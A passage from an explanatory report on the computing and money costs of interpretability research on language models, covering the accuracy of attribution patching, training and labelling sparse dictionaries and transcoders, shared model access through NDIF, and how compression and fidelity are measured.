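Δ = δ · ∫₀¹ ∇R(a + tδ) dt

so averaging the gradient at enough points between a and a + δ gives the right answer. The trouble is that every part needs its own series of points. With ten points per head, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the cost at about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more. A variant of edge attribution, EAP-IG, moves all parts along the path together and so needs only one series for the whole model, but it no longer isolates the effect of changing a single part.

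### How far off the estimates are

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with real patches on 14 combinations of model and task. Their measure is the average error on the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. It ran from 7% to 69%. They also tested a correction that adds the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ, either in one go or in five smaller steps along the path. Some of their results:

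| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | In five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, names | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The corrections mostly work well on the names task, where the model has to identify which of two people a sentence refers to, but they do little for recalling facts, as in the Dallas example. Part of the difference may be that the facts test replaced a word with a random one, a cruder change than swapping Dallas for Oakland. That can't explain all of it, because a task about comparing numbers also used random replacements, and its errors were smaller than those on the facts test in every model that had both tests.

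Ranking the parts is easier than estimating the size of their effects. For the names task in GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 heads that real patching ranked highest. A head known to detect repeated words ranked 7th with real patching but only 27th with attribution patching.

AtP* corrects the attention calculation next to the patched part, but Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in estimating a patch's effect arises later, in how the rest of the network responds. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the part itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction captures this larger effect but requires two backward passes per head. That does not seem to save computation, since a real patch takes one forward pass per head and has no error.

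Using the compute for real patches looks like the better idea, and in October 2026 the same two researchers and a colleague did so. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) starts from the observation that, within one prompt, the errors for many parts tend to have the same sign. Its method, Guided-AP, uses 256 real patches per layer. Some go to a representative sample of neurons, and the median error of that sample is used to shift all the unmeasured estimates. The remaining patches go to the neurons with the largest estimated effects.

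On Gemma 2 9B, this took 1.3 to 2.1 seconds per layer and reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. For the names task, the total error fell below 1% of the total effect. Reaching that level would otherwise have taken 2,416 real patches and 16 seconds. At that rate, patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer would take about a minute and a half. In a task about matching verbs to their subjects, however, 32 real patches were enough to get below 1% in under half a second, so the sample wasn't worth the time.

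Zhang, Zheng and Wang also tried learning each part's typical error from a few prompts and using it to correct the part's average effect over many others. For facts, this cut the error by 75% to 79% in two models from Alibaba, far better than the second-order term did on single prompts in other models. On the names task, it increased the error in one of the two models' averages by 52%. Learning the typical errors also requires exact patches, so where the correction helped, it saved computation overall only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. They tested heads and neurons but left latents, which they consider the most computationally demanding parts to patch, for future work.

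## The cost of training and labelling sparse dictionaries

Before researchers can patch latents or draw an attribution graph, someone has to train a dictionary and work out what its latents respond to. Training a typical dictionary takes less compute per token than running the model that supplies the activations. The total is large because a thorough study of one model requires hundreds of dictionaries.

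### The arithmetic of one dictionary

The encoder of an SAE multiplies an activation of n numbers by a matrix with n × M entries, where M is the width of the dictionary. This takes a multiplication and an addition per entry, or 2nM FLOPs, and the decoder takes the same again. The backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass, because it computes gradients both for each matrix and for that matrix's input. Training therefore takes

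4nM + 8nM = 12nM

FLOPs per token. (The encoder's input is a fixed activation that training can't change, so a program could skip that gradient and get by with 10nM.) For the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B and a dictionary with 131,072 latents, this gives

12 × 3,584 × 131,072 ≈ 5.6 billion

The formula for FLOPs per token can be checked against the time Lieberum and colleagues needed per batch, which was 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips. By the formula, a batch of 4,096 activations takes 23 trillion FLOPs, so each chip was doing 64 trillion per second. A TPUv3 chip can do at most 123 trillion per second, which would put the chips at 52% of their maximum, close to the 50.8% that Lieberum and colleagues give.

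Running Gemma 2 9B takes about 18 billion FLOPs per token, over three times as much as training this dictionary on the model's activations. Training the dictionary on 8 billion tokens takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or about a day on the eight chips.

Most of the decoder's multiplications add nothing to its output. If 50 of a dictionary's 131,072 latents are active on a token, the decoder still multiplies the directions of the other 131,022 by zero and adds up the results. This is often still the fastest method, because GPUs and TPUs are so good at multiplying large matrices.

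### Hundreds of dictionaries

Training a dictionary with 131,072 latents for each of the 126 sites in Gemma 2 9B takes about 710 billion FLOPs per token, or 40 times as much as running the model. Each dictionary also needs a choice of L0. A low L0 gives shorter lists of latents to read, and a high one gives better reconstructions. Because researchers don't agree on how to measure which dictionary is best, Lieberum and colleagues released about five versions of each on average. For this width and model, that means about 630 day-long training runs, which together take about 200 times as much computing per token as running the model.

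For every dictionary in Gemma Scope's main release, the formula gives a combined training compute of about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs for one version of each and 5.9 × 10²² for five, using the number of tokens each was trained on. The 126 dictionaries just described account for about half of the total. Six dictionaries with a million latents each account for another 30%, because they are so wide and were trained on 16 billion tokens. Running the models once to collect the activations adds only one or two percent.

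In their paper, Lieberum and colleagues put the total at over 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In the announcement of the release, Lieberum and colleagues put it at about 15% of the computing for Gemma 2 9B. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, while Google trained the 9B model on 8 trillion:

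20% of GPT-3: 0.20 × 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 6.3 × 10²²

15% of Gemma 2 9B: 0.15 × 6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²²

So the two statements agree, and the estimate from the list of dictionaries is only about a tenth lower. Test runs may explain the difference. Google trained Gemma 2 9B to imitate the predictions of a larger model, and the 15% leaves out the computing needed to produce those predictions. Including it would make the percentage a little lower.

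The same multiplication limits other teams. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba trained dictionaries for the company's Qwen3 chat models on 14 H20 GPUs. They covered every layer of the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models at three sites. The smallest model has 28 layers, so with three sites per layer, two widths and two values of L0, it needs 336 dictionaries. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they have so far released dictionaries only for the residual stream in the first nine layers. Even at Alibaba, they call a comprehensive set highly resource-intensive.

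### Transcoders that span layers

Cross-layer transcoders, which make circuits simpler, cost a good deal more. An ordinary transcoder has one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix, so a set for L layers has 2L matrices. In a cross-layer transcoder, the latents that read at the first layer need a separate decoder for each of the L layers they write to, those at the second layer need L − 1, and so on. The number of matrices is

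L + L(L + 1)/2

which grows roughly with the square of L. If the program multiplies every matrix in full, so does the number of FLOPs. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so it needs 377 matrices, compared with 52 for separate transcoders. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and needs 2,015, compared with 124. Its activations are also longer, so each matrix is larger. With 16,384 latents per layer, a cross-layer transcoder would have about 7 billion parameters for the 1B model and 177 billion for the 27B.

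For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind reduced the cost in three ways:

1. Sparse kernels, which are low-level routines that skip the zeros, read only the decoder directions of latents that are active. With these, the number of FLOPs grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.
2. The decoder weights are too large for one chip, so the team split them across many. The more usual approach is to give every chip a full copy of the weights and a different part of the data, but then the chips have to exchange gradients for all the weights at every step.
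3. Training began from finished single-layer dictionaries, which are quicker to train and easy to train side by side.

Joining the single-layer dictionaries gave many latents that represented nearly the same concept at different layers. The team therefore selected latents starting from the earliest layer, and each time it picked one, it removed the most similar latents in later layers. The combined dictionary began with a high L0, which the team lowered to its target over 50,000 steps. In one dictionary trained this way, the latents' directions were still fairly close to their starting points at the end, so they came largely from the single-layer dictionaries.

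Google DeepMind released cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. For the 4B, 12B and 27B models, it released separate transcoders for every layer, along with crosscoders, a type of SAE that reconstructs activations at several layers at once (four in this case). The company doesn't say why it stopped at 1B, but the arithmetic above suggests that size was the reason. Google DeepMind says the whole project already involved training over a trillion parameters.

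### What open projects report

Anyone with one well-equipped machine can train a cross-layer transcoder for a small model. *CLT-Forge* reports two such runs, each on eight H100 GPUs:

| | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per layer | 24,576 | 65,536 |
| Training tokens | 209 million | 307 million |
| Running time | 5 h 4 min | 17 h 35 min |
| GPU-hours | 41 | 141 |
| L0 at the end | 10.0 | 22.5 |
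| Unexplained variance | 25% | 25% |

The Llama run was short because it used few tokens. Training on 8 billion tokens, as is typical for a Gemma Scope dictionary, would have taken about 3,700 GPU-hours at the same speed. It isn't clear how much the extra training would have helped, but this transcoder has room to improve because it misses a quarter of the variation in the MLP outputs.

Memory is the first obstacle in a run like this. With 16 layers, the transcoder has 152 matrices and 20.4 billion parameters, more than 16 times as many as the model it describes. (The formula in *CLT-Forge* leaves out the decoders that write to a latent's own layer, so it gives 18.3 billion.) Training has to store each weight, its gradient and the optimizer's two running averages. Even at 2 bytes per number, these take up 163 gigabytes, about twice the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100.

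*CLT-Forge* splits the latents across GPUs. Each GPU processes the same tokens and computes its latents' contribution to the reconstruction, and the GPUs then add up these contributions. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, the contributions contain about 270 million numbers, whereas GPUs with full copies of the weights would have to exchange 20 billion gradients.

The library also measures when looking up only the active directions is faster than multiplying the whole matrix. With 65,536 latents per layer, this happens when fewer than about 100 are active. At that point, the full multiplication does over 600 times as many operations in the same time, because GPUs are much slower at scattered lookups. The number of active latents (L0) starts high and falls during training, so the program begins with full multiplication and switches to lookups automatically. In the Llama run, L0 dropped below 100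 about a third of the way through.

Ordinary transcoders take less compute to train for their size than cross-layer transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that training a transcoder on a single layer took about three hours on one H200 GPU in most configurations. Training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 GPU-hours, as much as *CLT-Forge* needed for a single cross-layer transcoder on a model a quarter of the size. This comparison is rough because the two projects may have used different widths and numbers of tokens.

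Finding good settings can take more computing than the final training. In the same paper, training runs and comparisons of settings at just one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 GPU-hours, over twice as much as training the transcoders for all the layers. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), training the transcoders, including debugging, took about 800 hours on B200 GPUs, a newer and faster type. Other researchers can use the finished transcoders to reproduce the rest of the experiments on a single workstation GPU.

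### How a language model labels a latent

A newly trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions with no descriptions. People can label a few hundred latents by reading the texts that activate them, but Gemma Scope has more than 30 million, so language models usually write the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used three-step procedure.

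The first step is to run the model and the dictionary over 10 million tokens and record where each latent is active. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, this would take about half an hour on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion FLOPs per second. This sample is small, though. In dictionaries with 131,000 latents, 15% were never active and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, those shares fell to 1% and 15%.

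Next, an explainer model (here Llama 3.1 70B) receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. Given excerpts in which the latent is active on "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", it might write that the latent responds to idioms. If the excerpts all come from the texts that activate the latent most strongly, the description tends to be too narrow.

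Last, a scorer model tests the description. In what Paulo and colleagues call detection, the scorer is given the description and a mixture of new texts, and picks out those that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Suppose a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" would lead the scorer to pick too many texts, and "stop after don't" would lead it to miss some.

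### The price of a million labels

Companies that sell access to language models charge separately for the tokens they read and the tokens they write. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives the cost of one description as

cost = P_in × (T_prompt + T_latent) + P_out × T_out

where P_in and P_out are the two prices per token, T_prompt is the length of the instructions, T_latent the length of the excerpts, and T_out the length of the answer. The non-profit research group EleutherAI measured an average of 963 tokens in and 30 out per description. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, costs $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, so a million descriptions cost

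963 × $0.15 + 30 × $0.60 ≈ $162

which fits EleutherAI's own figure of $160. Paulo and colleagues estimate $200 with their longer excerpts and Llama. A stronger model costs far more for the same work. *Semantic Regexes* puts the price of describing one set of GPT-2 latents at $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with the full GPT-4o.

Scoring descriptions of latents usually costs more than writing them. A detection or fuzzing call covers five texts, and making one call for each of a million latents costs $125 with GPT-4o mini, nearly as much as writing the descriptions. EleutherAI used 70 texts per latent for each of the two tests, which takes 28 calls per latent, or about $3,500 per million latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which used 100 texts for each test, reports spending $5 on describing 540 latents and $45 on scoring the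 descriptions. A researcher who only wants to know how readable a dictionary is overall can avoid most of the scoring cost by scoring a sample of its latents.

These scores already take much less compute than simulation, the older method, in which the scorer predicts how active the latent is on every token. Simulation needs about 24,000 tokens of input for five texts. Paulo and colleagues also tried replacing the scorer with a model of only 400 million parameters that measures how similar a description is to each text. This was the fastest method.

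Recent projects tend to spend more on each latent. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has a language model propose a description, write test sentences, check whether they activate the latent, and revise the description, four times over. This takes 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens per latent, and costs 34 times as much as a single description. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which deals with cross-layer transcoders, estimates $0.0235 to describe and evaluate one latent at 2026 prices. Scaled up to a million latents, the costs are:

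| Work done for each latent | Language model | Cost per million latents |
|---|---|---|
| One description | GPT-4o mini | $160 |
| One description | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing, five texts | GPT-4o mini | $125 |
| Simulation, five texts | GPT-4o mini | $4,700 |
| Agent with 13 calls | GPT-4o mini | $6,000 |
| Description and evaluation, cross-layer latents | OpenAI model, 2026 prices | $23,500 |
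| Agent with 13 calls | Frontier models | up to about $125,000 |

Labelling can therefore cost more than training. The Llama transcoder from *CLT-Forge* has just over a million latents and took 141 GPU-hours to train, which would cost about $700 at $5 per GPU-hour. Describing each latent once with GPT-4o mini would add about $170, but describing and evaluating them at the price in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* would add nearly $25,000.

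Few studies need a label for every latent. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* counts an average of 4,188 active latents per prompt in Llama 3.2 1B, counting a latent once for each token on which it is active, and labelling them all would cost up to $98. Its method first estimates which latents affect the output, then labels at most 100 of them for $2.35. The saving shrinks over many prompts, because the same latents recur and each needs only one label. Many researchers pay nothing because Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, already has labels for their latents. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), GPT-4o mini writes these labels by default, though the site also offers some from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

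The methods that need little computing use only the text that activates a latent, so they can miss its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. Its description scored only 0.6 in detection. To find out what such a latent does, a researcher has to change its value while the model writes and have a scorer read the results, which means running the original model again for every latent.

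*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) labels latents without example texts. It feeds a latent's direction into a language model trained to describe such directions, which avoids searching millions of tokens for excerpts. It also worked on dictionaries it was not trained on. But its main test measures agreement with descriptions from an existing pipeline, so a label that reproduces that pipeline's mistakes can still score well.

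## Who can afford to do this research

Lieberum and colleagues say the high cost of training a full set of SAEs limits research outside industry, which is partly why Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope. Most earlier work with SAEs on modern models covered only the residual stream at a single layer. Many of those SAEs were also trained on companies' private models, so other researchers couldn't easily build on them.

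The wider argument that cost decides who can study language models has three premises:

1. The behaviour most worth explaining appears in large models.
2. Studying large models takes hardware that most groups don't have.
3. Free dictionaries and shared services don't make up for the missing hardware.

Each of these is true for some kinds of work and false for others.

### What recent studies report spending

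Several papers list the GPU time they used. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a new training loss, mainly on Pythia-160M, a very small open model. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders that others had already trained and worked on better ways to describe their latents.

The table below converts GPU time into dollars at rental prices from autumn 2026. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median of $5.45 an hour for the newest chips, including the B200, and $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, including the A100. The H200 is in the older group but costs more than that group's median, so the table uses the price of $4.59 an hour listed in *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (JarvisLabs, 2026).

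| Work | Source | GPU time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transcoder for one layer | *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | 3 H200-hours | $14 |
| Analysing 1,000 latents of released transcoders | Golimblevskaia and colleagues | 13–25 A100-hours | $21–$40 |
| One SAE | Cui and colleagues | 24 A100-hours | $38 |
| All training runs and sweeps at one layer of Gemma 3 4B | *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | 300 H200-hours | $1,400 |
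| Transcoders for a study of tool calls | *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* | 800 B200-hours | $4,400 |
| All experiments with published results | *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | 1,000–1,200 H200-hours | $4,600–$5,500 |

A small research grant could cover any of these, though $5,000 is a lot for a student working alone. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a paper by two people, had support from Anthropic's fellowship programme, a grant from BlueDot and computing time from a company called White Circle.

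The cheapest rows understate the cost of a whole study. Cui and colleagues compared three versions of the loss at each of Pythia's 12 layers, which requires 36 SAEs. At 24 hours each, they would take 864 A100-hours and cost about $1,400. The total for *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* leaves out exploratory runs that produced no published numbers.

A suite on the scale of Gemma Scope would cost far more than such budgets allow. Its training would require 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs, or 175,000 GPU-hours on A100s that sustain 100 trillion FLOPs per second. That would cost about $280,000, excluding storage.

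Prices also depend on when and where a group rents. GPUPriceBook (2026) found offers in June that would cut the sums in the table by a quarter to a half. According to JarvisLabs, the large cloud companies charge $10.00 to $10.60 per hour for an H200 and rent them only in groups of eight, so a three-hour run that needs one GPU would cost at least $240 instead of $14. JarvisLabs competes with these companies, so it has a reason to stress the difference. The investor Tunguz reported that the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. That would have raised the price of 800 B200-hours from about $1,850 to $3,960, a problem for groups that have to fix a budget a year ahead.

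### Does the behaviour need a large model?

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to trace circuits in larger models to understand chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, or in-context learning, where it picks up a task from examples in the prompt. The title of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* indicates that planning ahead may be another ability that requires studying larger models.

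But small models already do many things that matter in practice. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, a paper by university researchers, examines how a model chooses between answering directly and calling a tool, such as a web search. It covers seven models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. In each one, patching a single activation at a particular place made the model call a tool on at least 93.5% of prompts it had previously answered directly. A group that could afford to study only the 4B model would have found much the same mechanism. The experiment can't show whether a model with a trillion parameters also has it.

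Checking whether a small model shows the behaviour a group wants to study takes little compute, because the group only has to run the model normally. If the model doesn't show the behaviour, the group needs a larger one, however efficient its methods are.

### What it costs to work on a large open model

*NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract, attributes the field's focus on small models to limits on computing. The abstract describes a service meant to remove those limits, so its authors have a stake in the claim, but the hardware used in the papers above is consistent with that claim. Cui and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, used GPUs with 24 and 40 gigabytes of memory. Golimblevskaia and colleagues, at a Fraunhofer institute and a university in Berlin, measured their computing requirements on a GPU with 40 gigabytes. Gemma 3 27B takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so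 none of these GPUs could hold it alone.

Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models that doesn't split its work among specialised parts, takes up 810 gigabytes. Eight H200s can hold it, and they cost about $37 an hour at JarvisLabs' price. Whether that is expensive depends on what the researcher does with them. The following estimates assume that each GPU sustains 100 trillion FLOPs per second:

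| Work on Llama 3.1 405B | GPU-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for a probe, 300 texts of 100 tokens | 0.07 | $0.30 |
| Patching every head at every position, one pair of 100-token prompts | 363 | $1,700 |
| Activations for a dictionary, 160 million tokens | 360 | $1,700 |
| Activations for a dictionary, 8 billion tokens | 18,000 | $83,000 |

Running the model for a probe takes about half a minute, and loading the weights would probably take longer. The researcher would pay for at most an hour or two on eight GPUs. Hardware cost is therefore a weak reason not to probe large open models, although someone still has to get the software running on all eight GPUs at once.

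Few groups can spend $83,000 collecting activations for a dictionary before they start training it. Koriagin and colleagues needed only 160 million distinct activations to train a dictionary with 128,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. If that many are also enough for the 405B model, which they did not test, collecting them would cost about as much as patching the heads for one pair of prompts, as the row with 160 million tokens shows.

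### Borrowing a model

A researcher who doesn't want to rent eight GPUs can use a copy of the model that someone else is already running. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a public service for this, developed by Northeastern University with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is free for research. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) describes the service and NNsight, the open-source library researchers use to reach it.

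An experiment on NDIF works as follows.

1. The researcher writes code in the style of PyTorch that names a model, a prompt, the layers to read or change, and the results to keep.
2. NNsight doesn't carry out these operations straight away. It records them as an intervention graph, a list of operations and how they depend on each other, and sends this to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs the prompt through a model that is already in its GPUs' memory. When the forward pass reaches one of the named layers, the server carries out the researcher's operations on the real activations.
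4. The server sends back the values that the researcher asked to save.

With this, someone with a laptop could run the Oakland sentence through Llama 3.1 405B, replace one activation with its Dallas counterpart, and receive only the scores of "Austin" and "Sacramento". They can also request gradients, which attribution patching needs. *NNsight and NDIF* lets the same code run locally or remotely, so the researcher can find mistakes on a small model first.

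Sharing GPUs saves money because interpretability research uses them in short bursts. A person who rents eight H200s pays for them even while reading the last result and thinking about the next experiment. On a shared service, other people's experiments can run during that time.

NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* features several models, including Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the much older GPT-J and an image generator. Users can also ask NDIF to load other models, including checkpoints (copies saved during training), which are useful for studying how a mechanism develops.

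The main technical limit on using NDIF is the network connection. Each residual stream activation in Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 numbers, or 32,768 bytes at 16 bits each. Saving one activation for each of 300 texts means downloading about 10 megabytes. Saving one for each of 8 billion tokens would mean downloading 262 terabytes, which would take 24 days at a gigabit per second. It would also tie up a shared model for a long time. NDIF therefore suits probes and patches much better than dictionary training, which groups find hardest to pay for.

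The service also depends on public money. *NAIRR at 2 years*, from the US National Science Foundation, describes it as a resource for US researchers that draws on a national computing programme. Groups in other countries can't be sure they will keep the same access.

### What released dictionaries can replace

Instead of paying to train a dictionary, researchers can use one that somebody else has trained. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 is free to download, and users can load a dictionary with a few lines of Python. They can choose widths from 16,000 to a million latents and three levels of L0 at four depths in each model, but have fewer options at the other layers. The company recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks.

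Llama Scope provides dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, and both Alibaba and independent researchers have published dictionaries for Qwen3. Neuronpedia hosts many of these dictionaries and displays attribution graphs, so a person without a GPU can trace how one latent affects another on a given prompt.

A small group can afford to analyse a sample of the latents in released transcoders, but analysing all of them costs far more. Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B over 24 million tokens once and stored the active latents, which took 5 hours on one A100. Finding which earlier tokens and latents activate each of 1,000 latents took another 8 hours. Checking how those 1,000 latents affect the next 15 tokens the model writes adds about 12 more. The Gemma 2 2B transcoders have about 426,000 latents across all layers. Analysing every one at these rates would take 3,400 GPU-hours, or 8,500 with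 the effects on output, and cost $5,500 to $13,600.

The same paper offers a method that takes much less computation and derives a latent's meaning from the transcoder's weights. It looks for tokens whose embeddings match the latent unusually well, adds candidates from strongly connected latents in earlier layers, and keeps those that activate the latent when the model processes them alone. It needs no large collection of text and no second language model. The method produced descriptions for 33% of the latents in Gemma 2 2B and 59% in GPT-2, but it can't describe latents that respond only to a particular context.

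Free labels can also be wrong or incomplete, and their errors carry over into any work that relies on them. On Neuronpedia, one latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a label about Python code that draws charts, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that the texts that activate the latent most strongly also often contain the word "receptor". They add that, to their knowledge, nobody has documented in detail how Neuronpedia produces its labels.

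Released dictionaries are least useful to people who study dictionaries themselves. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* had 13 released transcoders available, but training new ones still took roughly three quarters of its itemised GPU time. One of its questions was whether two transcoders trained from different random starting points learn the same latents, which can't be tested with a suite that has only one trained version of each transcoder. Cui and colleagues also had to train their own SAEs because they were testing a new training method.

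The available suites also don't cover mixtures of experts, the design that most of the strongest open models now use. In these models, each MLP block consists of many smaller networks, and only a few of them process each token. All 13 transcoders describe dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and the largest of these models has 27 billion parameters. The paper advises against transcoders with an expansion factor below four, and says that this practically rules out transcoders for mixtures of experts.

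Each layer of Qwen 3.5 35B has about 131,600 neurons, counting all its experts. If the factor means four latents per neuron, a transcoder for one layer needs over 526,000 latents, and a set for all 40 layers would have 86 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model. No such set is available to download today, and a university group could not easily afford to train one, though somebody with a large budget could train and release it.

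### Closed models

All of these savings depend on access to a model's activations, and only the company that owns a closed model's weights has that access. Anthropic's probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 needs very little computing, but no outside group could have built it on any budget. Cutting the computing needed for interpretability a hundredfold would let the company's own staff do more research on these models, but it wouldn't help outside researchers study them.

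Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that lack of access to models is the more important barrier. They say American AI companies hold back interpretability by blocking this access, while foreign competitors allow it. Bau also helped to create NDIF, which the paper presents as part of the solution. The objection is strong when the question is about a particular closed product, such as whether Claude or GPT hides something from its users. A finding about an open model can suggest what to look for in the closed one, but can't settle the question.

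The objection is weaker against reducing costs in general. Researchers already have the weights of Llama 3.1 405B and of Kimi K2, from which Goodfire collected activations, and the obstacles to studying these models are money and engineering.

A company could also give outsiders access without giving them the weights. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NNsight as a form of structured access, in which researchers examine and modify a large model that stays on its owner's servers. The company would have to restrict what researchers can request, since NNsight normally exposes a model's parameters as well as its activations. Activations alone might help a competitor imitate the model. Returning only probe scores or the latents active on each token would reveal less, but outside researchers would have to trust that the company's dictionary had not left out what they were looking for.

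## What compression and fidelity mean, and how they are measured

Compression can mean sharing only the latents active on each token instead of the full activations, storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, or training one dictionary for a whole model instead of one per layer. These savings are largely unrelated. Fidelity is also ambiguous, because a representation can match the original almost perfectly on one measure and badly on another.

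### Shorter descriptions, fewer bits, fewer parts

The table compares these savings for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per activation. It assumes dictionaries with 16,384 latents, of which 82 are active per token.

| Representation | Bits per activation | Trained numbers for all 26 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation, 16 bits per number | 36,864 | 0 |
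| Full activation, 4 bits per number | 9,216 | 0 |
| Active latents, one dictionary per layer | 2,460 | 1.96 billion |
| Active latents, one dictionary for all layers | 2,460 | 75 million |

The full activation takes 2,304 × 16 = 36,864 bits. To describe it with latents, one only has to record which latents are active and how strongly. Picking out one latent among 16,384 takes 14 bits, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384, and its value takes another 16:

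82 × (14 + 16) = 2,460

This is 15 times fewer bits, though the description is no longer exact.

An SAE compresses only by describing each activation more briefly. Its values still take 16 bits each, and its encoder and decoder add parameters to the model's own. One encoder and decoder together have about 75 million parameters, as many numbers as 32,768 activations. A set for all 26 layers has about three quarters as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B. Training one SAE of this width on 4 billion tokens takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or about five hours on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion FLOPs per second, whereas rounding the activations to 4 bits needs no training.

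Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send activations to a friend. The friend needs the latents for every token and the decoder, which turns latents back into activations. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so its size matters less as the number of activations grows. In the example above, the decoder takes 604 million bits, and sending latents instead of activations saves 34,404 bits per token, so the whole message becomes shorter than the activations themselves after about 17,600 tokens. For the eight-word Dallas sentence alone, sending the activations would take far fewer bits.

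For the latents, their estimate is

bits per token ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits per value and D is the width of the dictionary. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 65 active latents out of 25,000, and 7 bits per value, they get 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the full activation. That is a saving of less than four times. They point out that the comparison is slightly unfair, because this dictionary explains only 93% of the variance.

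Under the formula, a lower L0 doesn't always give a shorter description. Suppose a dictionary had one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one was ever active. Identifying that latent would take about 2,000 bits, more than the 65 ordinary ones need. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, which seems to come from multiplying two terms that their formula adds.) Such a dictionary would also be useless for interpretation, because it would only memorise texts. When Ayonrinde and colleagues tested dictionaries on images of handwritten digits, the one that gave the shortest description had latents for pen strokes, while wider ones had latents that looked like whole digits. This result is encouraging, but images of digits are much simpler than a language model's activations.

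Actual files take more space than these formulas suggest. Golimblevskaia and colleagues stored about 12 gigabytes per layer when they recorded the active latents of Gemma 2 2B's transcoders, which also have 16,384 latents per layer, over 24 million tokens. Full activations of the same length would take

24,000,000 × 2,304 × 2 bytes ≈ 111 gigabytes

so the saving was about nine times. At 30 bits per active latent, even 82 latents per token would fit in 7.4 gigabytes, and in the last eight layers only 13 to 41 were active. The files presumably also record where each token was, or use more bits per index than necessary.

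### Four measures of fidelity

**Unexplained variance** compares the reconstruction x̂ with the original activation x:

unexplained variance = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here E is an average over tokens and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one that always gives the average activation scores 1. Many papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 minus this number.

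**Added loss** compares the model's predictions:

added loss = loss(x̂) − loss(x)

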